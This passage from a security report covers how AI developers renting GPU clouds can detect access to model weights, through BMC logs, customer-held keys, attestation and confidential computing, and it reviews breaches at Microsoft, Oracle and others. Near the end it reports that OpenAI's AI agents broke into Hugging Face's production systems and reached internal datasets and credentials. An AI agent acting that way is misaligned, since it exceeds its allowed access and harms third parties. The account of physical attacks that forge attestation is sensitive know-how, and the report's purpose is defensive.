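Lava, runZero and Eclypsium all sell products for finding or fixing such problems. NVIDIA sells data center hardware, so it has less reason to exaggerate them. Its *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how its researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and built working exploits for nine. They warn that a compromised BMC can give an intruder "persistent, stealthy access to an entire fleet of devices".

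This evidence shows that attackers target servers through their BMCs and that at least one GPU provider had left this route open, but not that anyone has stolen model weights this way.

### What the customer takes on in exchange

A developer that runs its own operating system has to install security updates, keep GPU drivers current and maintain the job scheduler. Even professional providers often fall behind on this work. SemiAnalysis found that only a handful of the providers it tested had an automated system for tracking security bulletins, and most of the rest updated monthly or less often. Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates highly, was running an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. If the developer does this work worse than the provider would, it makes ordinary break-ins easier in order to detect a rarer kind.

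Repairs also get slower, because a provider engineer with read-only access can tell the developer which server is failing but can't log in and fix it. At nine interruptions a day, the developer needs its own people on call, or it will be tempted to give the provider a temporary administrator account. The arrangement was meant to remove that kind of access, so the developer should give any such account an expiry date and log everything done with it.

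Renting bare metal may also remove a barrier against intruders. When SemiAnalysis' testers broke out of containers at several providers, they were still inside a virtual machine and went no further. A bare-metal server has no virtual machine around the container. An intruder who gains administrator rights on the server may be able to reach the BMC, because the internal connections that Eclypsium examined don't check who is sending commands. A break-in that began with the customer's own mistake could then spread to a layer where the customer can't see it.

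How much a developer gains from bare metal depends on the hypervisor it gives up. AWS designed its Nitro hypervisor to keep staff out, so removing it might help little, but removing a conventional hypervisor closes a route to the weights. Frontier developers at GPU neoclouds usually don't share servers with other tenants anyway, so bare metal is probably the better choice for them, as long as the provider has closed off the BMC and DPU.

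### What a bare-metal customer can ask for

SemiAnalysis considers it a design mistake to give tenants access to the BMC network, because a tenant might reach other customers' servers. CoreWeave makes an exception for very large customers, who connect through a gateway. Rules on the DPU limit them to the BMCs of their own servers.

Most customers would do better to ask for records:

- every BMC login, remote-console session, power cycle and firmware update on their servers, with the account and the time
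- the version and cryptographic fingerprint of the BMC, DPU and motherboard firmware on each server, at handover and after every repair
- every change to the DPU's software and network rules
- a list of the accounts and keys that the provider has left on the servers

The BMC records should go to the developer's SIEM in real time. The developer could then check whether they explain any restart it didn't order. An intruder who controls a BMC may be able to falsify its log, so the developer should also ask for the connection records from the gateway in front of the management network.

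Fingerprints are useful only if the developer knows the correct values, and they are more convincing when the hardware signs them, through attestation. In 2019 Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues found no standard way for an outside party to check GPU and network card firmware this way. A developer should therefore ask which components the fingerprints cover, rather than rely on the provider's general statement that it verifies its firmware.

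The contract could also require the provider to rewrite the BMC and DPU firmware and change the BMC passwords before handing over a server. The same should apply when a server returns from repair, since it may have been out of the developer's sight for days. The developer can keep its own list of serial numbers, as Eclypsium did, to at least check that the same server came back.

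## The case for customer-held keys and attested hardware

A developer that gets BMC logs or a staff-access log from its provider is still reading the provider's own account, which may be incomplete or false. Supporters of a more technical approach would rather rely on encryption keys that the provider doesn't hold, and on reports about a machine signed by its own hardware. The technology outlet VentureBeat presents NVIDIA's newest servers as a way for security leaders to check their cloud cryptographically instead of relying on "contractual trust".

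This approach still works when the provider's log fails. If someone bypasses the provider's official tools and copies a checkpoint from the storage backend, and no log records it, they still can't read the file without requesting the key from a system that the developer controls. The developer can refuse the request and has a record of it.

### Who holds the keys to stored files

Cloud companies usually encrypt stored files with keys they hold themselves, as Microsoft does by default on Azure. This protects the files if someone steals a disk, but it does much less against someone inside the provider's systems, because those systems can decrypt the files without the customer's approval.

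With a **customer-managed key**, the customer creates the key, sets the rules for its use and can revoke it. Microsoft sells three versions for Azure. The cheapest stores keys in software, the next in tamper-resistant hardware shared by several customers, and the most expensive in hardware dedicated to one customer. Microsoft runs the service that stores the keys, though it presents these options under the heading "You Hold the Keys".

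Some GPU neoclouds also offer customer-managed keys. CoreWeave lets customers manage the keys for its AI Object Storage, according to a page last modified on September 30, 2026. These keys matter because CoreWeave's access approvals don't list the storage backend. CoreWeave also warns that encryption differs between its storage products, so a shared file system may not have the same option.

An **externally held key** stays with another company or on the developer's own machines, so the cloud's storage service has to send a request outside the cloud whenever it needs the key. Google supports this through a list of partner companies, and AWS has a similar feature called an external key store. But if the outside key manager fails, the developer can't open its own checkpoints.

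A developer can also encrypt checkpoints on the training servers before uploading them, so that the storage service never handles the key at all.

| Arrangement | Who stores the key | What the developer sees if someone decrypts a file through the backend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held | Provider | Usually nothing | Provider's systems can decrypt alone |
| Customer-managed | Provider, under the customer's rules | An entry in the provider's key log | Provider runs the key service and writes the log |
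| Externally held | Developer or another company | A request to the outside key manager | An outage locks the developer out too |
| Encrypted before upload | Developer | Nothing, but the backend can't decrypt the file | The training servers hold the key in memory |

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes two weaknesses in customer-managed keys. If the cloud provider runs the key service, it could bypass the customer's rules and decrypt the model weights. An intruder in the customer's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rules. Moving the key outside the provider's cloud fixes the first problem, but the customer then has to build or buy a key service at least as secure as the provider's, which isn't easy.

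### What a key-use log can reveal

Storage systems commonly encrypt each file with its own data key, then encrypt that data key with a master key. The encrypted data key can be stored next to the file. To open the file, the storage service sends the key service a request to decrypt the data key, and the key service logs the request.

Suppose an employee of the provider reads a checkpoint through the storage backend at 3 a.m. The storage service's request log may not record the read, but if the backend had to unlock the data key, the key log will have an entry for that time. The developer knows whether any of its jobs was loading a checkpoint then, so it can tell whether the entry needs explaining.

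If the employee copies the encrypted file without opening it, the key log stays empty. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may keep such a copy for years, hoping to get the key later.

Google's Key Access Justifications feature adds a reason to each key request. Valente (2019) announced it for keys hosted outside Google, and it now also covers keys in Google's own key service, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. Depending on their package, customers can refuse requests with particular reasons, and some can have the outside key manager, rather than Google, enforce those refusals.

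Many of the reasons resemble those in Google's staff-access log. However, Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists two kinds that are especially useful here:

- **Automated systems.** Google leaves these out of its staff-access log. When they use a customer's key, for example to make a backup, the request gets its own code.
- **Recent emergency access.** Two codes that begin with "MODIFIED" warn the customer about the past seven days. Either a Google administrator reset the organization's main administrator account, or Google used emergency access on something in the same project or folder.

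The second kind is one of the clearest signals that providers document about their own unusual activity, and a developer should set an alarm for it.

Customers can learn very little from other codes. One means that no reason is available, perhaps because of a bug. Another appears when a technical problem stops Google from giving a precise reason, and the request may have come from the customer's own job, an automated system or a support engineer. Google recommends allowing requests with this code, because refusing them could cause an outage.

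Google Cloud says that refusing key requests for its own troubleshooting makes services less reliable and hinders recovery from outages, although support tickets typically don't need this type of access. A developer might refuse such requests for the key to its checkpoints and allow them for its other keys.

Google supplies the reason for each key request, so someone with enough control over Google's systems might be able to supply a false one. The request itself would be harder to hide if the key is held outside Google, because the outside key manager keeps its own record of when the request arrived.

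Key Access Justifications works only within Assured Workloads, Google's product for customers with strict regulatory needs. Google also exempts some features of its virtual machines and their disks from it, so a developer has to check whether its own cluster uses any of them.

### What happens once a job has the key

Google Cloud explains that Key Access Justifications only governs the step from stored data to data in use. When a training job restarts, it requests the key to load its latest checkpoint into memory, which adds one normal entry to the log. If someone who controls the host reads the weights from memory two days later, they don't need the key, so the log doesn't record the access.

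The same is true if a storage service keeps a data key in memory to avoid asking for it again, or if the developer encrypts its own checkpoints on the training servers, because whoever controls the machine can reach anything it has already unlocked.

On an ordinary virtual machine, a provider with control of the hypervisor can easily inspect or copy model weights and training data, according to Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services, starts from the same problem. AWS built Nitro to prevent its staff from accessing customer data this way.

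### How a confidential GPU machine gets its key

Confidential computing keeps memory encrypted and inaccessible to the host while the work runs. In attestation, the hardware signs a report of the firmware and software the machine has started. NVIDIA supports both on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, which include the H100 and B200, when paired with compatible Intel and AMD processors.

The sequence below combines the account in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) with the key-release design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

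1. The provider turns on the GPU's confidential mode and restarts it.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The main processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets, and takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU's firmware. They encrypt what they send each other from then on.
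4. The processor and the GPU each sign a report on their state. The GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory.
5. A verification service compares the reports with the expected fingerprints. NVIDIA offers such a service.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key to the model so that only this virtual machine can open it, and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.
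8. When the virtual machine shuts down, the driver clears the GPU, and the hardware destroys the temporary keys.

An administrator on the host can still see that the machine is running, but should find only encrypted data in its memory. The GPU also blocks a BMC from reaching the tenant's data on the card and gives the BMC only basic information about the card's health. That addresses part of the largest gap in bare-metal rentals. The provider can still cut the power or the network, and NVIDIA excludes such disruption from the threats it covers.

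Step 6 is the most informative for a developer because the key service receives every request for the model, including those it refuses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging these requests to trace illicit use. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs the weights. An unexpected request would then fail, and the developer would know roughly when legitimate requests should arrive.

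They also warn that if a developer finds a flaw in an old, approved version of the software and forgets to withdraw its approval, an intruder could start that version and receive the key, even though all the attestation reports would be accurate.

How independent the process is depends on who does the checking. In Microsoft's standard setup for confidential virtual machines without GPUs, Azure runs the host, Azure's attestation service checks the report, and Azure's key service releases the key to the disk. This would still make an attack difficult for an outsider who breaks into one host. But a developer worried about Microsoft itself would want someone else to check the report and release the key.

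### What AWS's attestation adds

AWS introduced EC2 instance attestation on September 23, 2025. According to AWS (2025), it also works on servers with GPUs and AI chips. The customer builds a system image with a known fingerprint, starts a server from that image, and asks NitroTPM, a security component of the Nitro System, for a signed report of what the server loaded.

AWS's key service can check this report automatically. As AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains, the customer writes the expected fingerprints into the rules for a key, and a server whose fingerprints differ can't use that key. The server also includes a public key in its report, and AWS encrypts the reply with this public key so that anyone who intercepts the reply can't read it.

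This defends well against an intruder who alters the image or starts a different one, but less well against AWS, which supplies the server, the component behind the signature, and the key service that checks it. AWS presents the feature mainly as a way to keep out the customer's own staff. In AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, Nitro protects the data from AWS employees, and attestation lets customers remove their own administrators' access and prove it.

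That is still useful to a frontier developer, since a stolen administrator account at the developer is probably more common than a dishonest AWS engineer. But it isn't independent evidence about AWS.

### Apple's public log of software releases

A signed fingerprint is useful only if the customer knows what the software it identifies does. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 to run AI requests that are too large for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images for its production servers and lists their fingerprints in a public log. The log is designed so that Apple can add entries but can't change old ones without detection.

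Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that the server's signed fingerprint is in the log and encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Outside researchers can download the images and look for ways the software might leak data. Apple also removed the remote login tools that its own engineers would normally use to fix a server.

The log makes secret changes harder. If someone at Apple wanted to run a version of the software that copied users' requests, they would have to either publish it where researchers could find it or run it on servers that iPhones would not send requests to.

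GPU clouds could let customers check the software layers they don't control. A provider could list every approved version of its host software, BMC firmware and DPU software, and the hardware could report which versions each server had started. Customers would then know about an unlisted version without waiting for the provider to tell them.

Apple's log lists the software releases that the servers may run, but it doesn't record events such as a technician opening a server. Apple's service also protects people's requests to a finished model, which is much easier than protecting a training run. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Apple will use NVIDIA GPUs to expand the service, again to answer requests.

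### How much of a training cluster the hardware can protect

A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data, so protecting it requires securing the connections between them as well as encrypting each GPU's memory.

On Hopper, the links between GPUs in the same server stay unencrypted even in the mode for eight GPUs. Blackwell can encrypt those links, but the feature arrived later than NVIDIA's descriptions suggested. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025, when NVIDIA's release notes still listed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer who tried it with eight GPUs found that the links didn't appear. NVIDIA replied that a later release would support it, and a customer eventually confirmed that it worked. Developers should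 check what the current driver supports before planning around a feature.

NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says these racks are in full production. This is a big improvement, but a cluster of about 4,600 GPUs, like NVIDIA's reference design, would need 64 racks, and data would still have to travel between them.

The network between servers is the hardest part. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that network cards normally copy data straight into GPU memory. Confidential mode blocks this on Blackwell, so data must go through the main processors at both ends. In their tests, transfers between processor and GPU were 15 to 19 times slower in this mode. A newer standard would let network cards join the protected area, but the necessary hardware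 and drivers weren't yet available for their system. They didn't measure training on more than one server.

Protection now slows training on a single server much less than it used to. Early in 2025, Lee and colleagues found that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection. The GPUs were encrypting and checking many small messages, and sending fewer, larger ones reduced the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 40 billion parameters on eight Blackwell B200s with far less slowdown, because Blackwell's links have their own encryption hardware.

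The performance overhead is lower still for inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured it on H100s, and NVIDIA published its own results for the B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

| Test | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs | 8.68 times as long on average; GPT-2-XL still 3.03 times as long after tuning |
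| Training, Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 11–13% longer per step; 24% with a compact 8-bit number format |
| Inference, Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Inference, Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | About 1–3% with suitable software; up to 39% without |
| Inference, NVIDIA | B300 | 1–7.5% lower throughput |

NVIDIA and Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, both have a commercial interest in reporting low figures. But both published their test settings, and Asad and Grunseid included their unfavorable results.

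An overhead of 11–13% would add 10 to 12 days to a 90-day training run. A developer might accept that to protect a frontier model. But this estimate holds only if the network between servers adds no further delay, which seems very unlikely on Blackwell.

All these figures are for NVIDIA's chips. AWS's instance attestation, as announced, should cover servers with Trainium, its own AI chip, but the attestation report describes the server's software image. AWS doesn't mention a separate signed report from the chip or encryption of the links between chips. Google uses its TPUs in Private AI Compute, a protected service for its own AI features announced in November 2025. A developer that rents TPUs or Trainium for training would need to ask the provider whether the protection extends to the chips and their connections, and how much it slows training.

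The most relevant new product for frontier developers is Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA launched on October 21, 2026. It lets them run sensitive work on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, including neoclouds, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says that AI labs operate and verify the machines themselves and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. This would combine the control of bare metal with hardware evidence. But NVIDIA describes it as a way to deploy models, so a developer should ask whether it also works for training across many racks.

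Some bare-metal servers allow simpler checks. Lambda gives its bare-metal customers access to the TPM, a chip that records what a server loads as it starts, so they can do their own attestation, though Lambda still operates the BMC.

### Why inference is easier to protect than training

Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to inference, leaving out training and the links between AI chips.

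The weights don't change during inference, so the developer can encrypt them once and needs only a fairly small program to load them, accept prompts and return answers. The same program can serve many models and may rarely change, so outsiders have time to examine it and its fingerprint stays valid for a long time. Companies already sell products based on this idea. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that aims to hide prompts and answers even from the infrastructure's operator. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives odds of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch something similar by mid-2027.

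During training, the weights change at every step, and the job must encrypt each new checkpoint before it leaves the protected machines. Engineers also change the training code often. Each change produces a new fingerprint that someone has to approve, and these approvals provide little protection if they become routine.

Confidential computing also removes tools that engineers use to fix slow or unstable runs. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling of GPU programs, since the measurements could leak protected data. NVIDIA offers a separate developer mode that turns the performance counters back on, but developers would probably want to use it on test runs rather than on the real model.

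If a developer protects the weights only during inference and trains on ordinary machines, a thief could steal an unencrypted copy from the training machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside protected machines or hardening the training servers as well as possible and destroying the unencrypted copy afterward. The second option is more practical today, but the developer must again rely on the provider during the months of training.

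### What a signed report leaves out

An attestation report shows a machine's state at one moment, not the history of what happened to it. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that its fingerprints reflect the server's state at startup. If someone changes the software while the server is running, the fingerprint changes only after a restart, and only if the change survives it. NVIDIA likewise describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup.

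If a machine passes its checks on Monday and an intruder gets in on Wednesday through a flaw in the approved software, Monday's report remains correct. A new report on Thursday could well look the same, because the machine started with the same software. Microsoft lets a confidential virtual machine request a new report while it is running, which helps detect some changes but doesn't show the developer who has accessed the machine.

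The report also doesn't list failed attempts. If an employee of the provider tries to read protected memory and gets only encrypted data, the developer may never hear about it. The attempt doesn't expose the weights, but the developer misses a warning. The same employee may try the storage backend next, and a staff-access log could have prompted questions before then.

A failed check is more visible but hard to interpret. The fingerprints won't match if someone has tampered with the firmware or if the provider has installed a routine update without telling the customer. A developer would want advance notice of updates, with the new fingerprints, so that it doesn't get used to ignoring failures.

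### The physical attacks of 2025

All of this depends on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 cast doubt on that: Battering RAM, from a team that included researchers at KU Leuven, and WireTap and TEE.fail, from teams that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. All three needed physical access to a server, and the equipment cost from about $50 to less than $1,000.

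Battering RAM defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors that use an older type of memory. WireTap extracted the key that an Intel server used to sign its attestation reports. TEE.fail did the same on newer servers, including those with the Intel and AMD protections that NVIDIA's confidential virtual machines depend on. It also showed that someone with such a key could make an unprotected GPU machine pass as a protected one.

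A valid signature therefore proves only that someone has the signing key, and the machine may still be unsafe. The developer would receive a normal report, release the model's key and see nothing wrong in its own records. The main evidence would be physical, such as a period when the server was offline, a door record or camera footage, and the provider holds most of it.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks like these fall outside the threats their protections cover. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper had already excluded "sophisticated physical attacks", but it gives spying on a server's memory connections as an example of a basic physical attack that the design should stop. TEE.fail was much closer to that example than to an attack that requires a specialist laboratory, so customers will find it hard to rely on the manufacturers' distinction between basic and sophisticated attacks.

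The replies make sense for a company that owns its servers and guards its own building. They help a tenant much less, because the guards work for the provider or its landlord. Confidential computing still protects the tenant from an intruder who reaches the host over the network, and from an employee who can log in but can't physically reach the machine. The tenant again needs the provider's door records and repair logs to guard against someone who can open the server.

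The key service gives the developer another chance to detect a fake machine, which still has to request the model's key. The developer knows when it is starting servers and how many, so it can refuse any request that doesn't match a planned start. If a server returns from an unexplained outage, the developer can treat it as new and withhold the key until someone has asked the provider what happened.

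## Who noticed when cloud providers were compromised

Most of the evidence so far comes from providers' descriptions of their own controls. Cases where those controls failed are a better test, but few are public in any detail. The best documented is the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

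### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and about 500 personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

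When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. Other services check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make its own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Exchange Online made it work for business and government accounts too. The group didn't need a customer's password, and the email service treated each visit as the mailbox owner's.

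### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team noticed odd activity in its mail systems on June 15. The next day it got several alerts from a rule its analysts had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records when someone opens items in a mailbox. The analysts knew which programs normally read the department's mail, so the rule could look for unusual ones. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) reports that a program that didn't normally open mailboxes was opening them.

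The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on June 16, about a month after the first known access.

Microsoft hadn't noticed the intrusion. It first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into people's devices, and it didn't discover until June 26 that someone was using Microsoft's own key. The Board also writes that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery two days later. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have detected the group on its own if it had set up alerts for tokens that its systems hadn't issued.

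The MailItemsAccessed log was available only to customers with a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. CISA later reenacted the email theft and concluded that the group couldn't have avoided creating entries in MailItemsAccessed. The other victims could therefore have had the same evidence if Microsoft had collected it for them.

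But they would also have had to read the log, which was very large. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed it in detail, whereas the State Department had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. An AI developer could similarly monitor a log of every read in the storage that holds its checkpoints. Far fewer programs have a reason to open a checkpoint than an email, so a rule that flags unfamiliar programs should raise fewer false alarms.

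### What the other victims could see

Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that the department was also a victim. Microsoft first reported that the group had taken data on June 21, but audit logs it supplied later showed access beginning on June 6.

The Commerce Department wanted to assess the damage itself and asked Microsoft for the records. Microsoft turned on premium logging, but this captured only new activity. It had never collected the earlier entries because Commerce hadn't had the license. Microsoft also had internal logs for tracking intruders. It gave Commerce parts of the department's own audit logs and some network addresses to search for, which weren't enough for a complete assessment.

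The UK's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims had no premium logs either. Microsoft's early advice led the agency to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from people's phones and other devices. The agency spent two days collecting as many of those devices as it could, which turned out to be a waste of time.

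Microsoft could see activity that no customer could. Once it had cancelled the stolen key, none of its own systems was using that key to sign tokens, so any further use had to be the group's. This helped Microsoft work out whose mail the group had read. The State Department noticed in its log that something was wrong, but Microsoft needed its own records to explain the intrusion and find most of the other victims.

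### How Microsoft told the victims

Microsoft contacted people by email, text message and pop-ups in its authenticator app. Some thought the messages were spam and ignored them, so the FBI arranged for someone to contact every account owner it had identified.

Congressman Don Bacon got an email asking him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent and changed the password without using the link. About a month later, the FBI told him that someone had broken into his account. The Commerce Department complained that Microsoft publicly named it as a victim on July 11 without warning it first.

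A developer could avoid some of this confusion by agreeing with its provider in advance on whom to contact and how to confirm that a notice is real.

### What remains unknown about the theft of the key

Microsoft couldn't tell the Board how or when Storm-0558 got the key. It had investigated 46 theories, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. It found no evidence of an insider.

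In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* seemed to explain how the group got the key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and Microsoft had saved a snapshot of the system's memory that accidentally included the key. Someone then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account.

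Microsoft had not found a snapshot containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but didn't correct its public account until March 12, 2024. Its leading hypothesis is still an operational error followed by theft through the engineer's account. In April 2025, it was still describing the methods it suspected the group had used (Microsoft, 2025). The Board couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys.

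Customers had to decide whether Microsoft's cloud was safe while believing that the company had found and fixed the cause. A GPU cloud's customers would be in the same position if model weights were stolen and they had only the provider's explanation.

Microsoft wrote that it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft because of its retention policies. It has since been introducing a two-year minimum for keeping security logs, but that might still have been too short. The group had access to the engineer's account at some point between April and August 2021, and Microsoft discovered the misuse of the key in late June 2023. Under a two-year rule, logs from before late June 2021 could already have been deleted. The Board recommended that providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years.

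### Wider access to logs

In July 2023, soon after the intrusion became public, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers with standard licenses would get detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. Microsoft would also keep the logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. CISA had been working with the company on this for over a year. The rollout took time, and in February 2024 CISA announced that the logs would be available to every federal agency that used Microsoft's audit service, regardless of the agency's license.

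More logs also mean more work for customers. Microsoft's Kahsen (2024), in *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, warned federal agencies that the added logging could send up to ten times as much data to their SIEMs. Kahsen calls two logs of users' searches critical, but they stay off unless the customer turns them on.

The Board recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, "including access by the CSP [cloud service provider] itself," keep the logs for at least six months, and give them to customers for free. Google's staff-access log comes fairly close, apart from its exceptions, but most GPU neoclouds don't document anything like it.

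The Board asked for a CISA-led task force to turn the recommendation into a standard, but it can no longer press for one. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, and in May a group of senators asked for the Board's return, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2025). Lawfare notes that the executive order creating the Board remained in force, so the Board could be revived.

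In its 2023 advisory, CISA told organizations to make sure their cloud contracts include appropriate monitoring of the provider's "presence, activities, and connections to the customer network". Customers can ask for this without waiting for a standard, and a frontier developer with a large contract is in a good position to do so.

### Oracle's disputed breach

On March 20, 2025, someone on a hacking forum offered to sell millions of records from Oracle's cloud servers. The seller said they came from more than 140,000 tenants and included encrypted or scrambled passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack*. Oracle denied that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud.

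No public account mentions a customer with a log of the intrusion. Customers could only compare the data the seller leaked with what they knew about their own users. Several organizations anonymously told the news site BleepingComputer that the leaked names and email addresses were real, according to ChannelE2E's *Customers Validate Exposed Oracle Data Amid Breach Denial*.

Oracle then began telling customers privately, reportedly in conversation rather than in writing. In early April, it told some clients that the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike were investigating, according to Reuters' *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*, which cites Bloomberg. Oracle sent written notices on April 7, 18 days after the seller's post.

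Oracle's notices didn't make clear what had happened. Oracle wrote that a hacker had published usernames from "two obsolete servers" that were never part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud service, and that nobody had viewed or stolen customer data from that service. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, believes the servers may have belonged to an older Oracle cloud service, often called Oracle Classic. If so, Oracle's denial was accurate but did little to reassure people whose details had leaked.

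Oracle also told some clients that the older system was last used in 2017, but the leaked data included records from late 2024 and 2025, according to Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach*. On April 16, CISA (2025) still described the scope and impact as unconfirmed. It advised organizations to reset affected passwords and look for credentials embedded in scripts and automation tools.

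It isn't clear who noticed the intrusion first. National Law Review dates the discovery to late February, several weeks before the data went on sale. If Oracle made that discovery, customers waited more than five weeks for anything in writing.

The dispute also shows how much a breach-notice clause depends on its definitions. Oracle treated the older servers as separate from its cloud service and didn't count usernames as customer data, though one critic argued that they could be. A developer's contract should require notice of a breach in any system that holds the developer's data or login details, including one the provider considers retired.

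### Microsoft's escorted engineers

The news organization ProPublica reported a different risk in July 2025. Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers weren't allowed to work on the systems directly, so US-based workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered commands for them. The escorts often lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

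The public learned of this arrangement from ProPublica's reporters, not from a customer log or an audit. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, told them he probably should have known about it. ProPublica didn't report that any engineer had misused the arrangement.

A staff-access log might not have helped much. The escort typed the commands, so a log could well have shown a cleared American worker doing approved maintenance. Even with a record as detailed as Oracle's list of commands, the customer would have had to work out who had written them. A developer negotiating for staff-access logs should therefore ask whether they identify everyone who directs the work, including contractors and staff abroad.

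Within days of the report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an outside audit of the escort program. Before then, the department had relied on Microsoft to supervise the work, with the escorts as the intended safeguard.

### How Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its own systems. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had entered its production systems on July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

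Users learned of the intrusion on July 16 from Hugging Face's blog post *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether customer data was affected and promised to contact any affected parties directly.

At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had found Hugging Face's credentials on July 19 while investigating its agents' behavior, and warned Hugging Face, which had already cancelled them. Hugging Face later published a 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

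This case supports AWS's argument that a provider is the best judge of what is normal in its own systems. Hugging Face noticed within about two days, while Storm-0558 read email for about a month before a customer complained. But the agents also left far more traces than a spy copying a few files would. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions over four and a half days, including those outside its own systems.

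### How the cases compare

| Case | Who noticed first | Record that showed it | What customers could see | How customers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, May–June 2023 | A customer, the State Department, on June 15–16 | Log of mailbox access | Mailbox access, but only with a premium license | Direct notices from June 19, some mistaken for spam; public post on July 11 |
| Oracle, early 2025 | Unclear; public from March 20 | The stolen data itself | Leaked samples | Private conversations, then written notices on April 7 |
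| Microsoft's escorts, reported July 2025 | Reporters, as far as the public knows | ProPublica's reporting; no log known | Little sign that engineers in China directed the work | Press report |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | Its own security monitoring | No user-facing record reported | Public post on July 16 |

A customer discovered the intrusion through a log in only one of these cases, but the provider had missed that one completely. The log worked because it recorded everyone who opened the mail, whoever they appeared to be. Google's staff-access log or Microsoft's Lockbox probably wouldn't have caught Storm-0558, because the group posed as the mailboxes' owners rather than requesting access as Microsoft staff. A customer-managed key probably wouldn't have stopped the group either, because an email service decrypts messages for anyone whose token it accepts.

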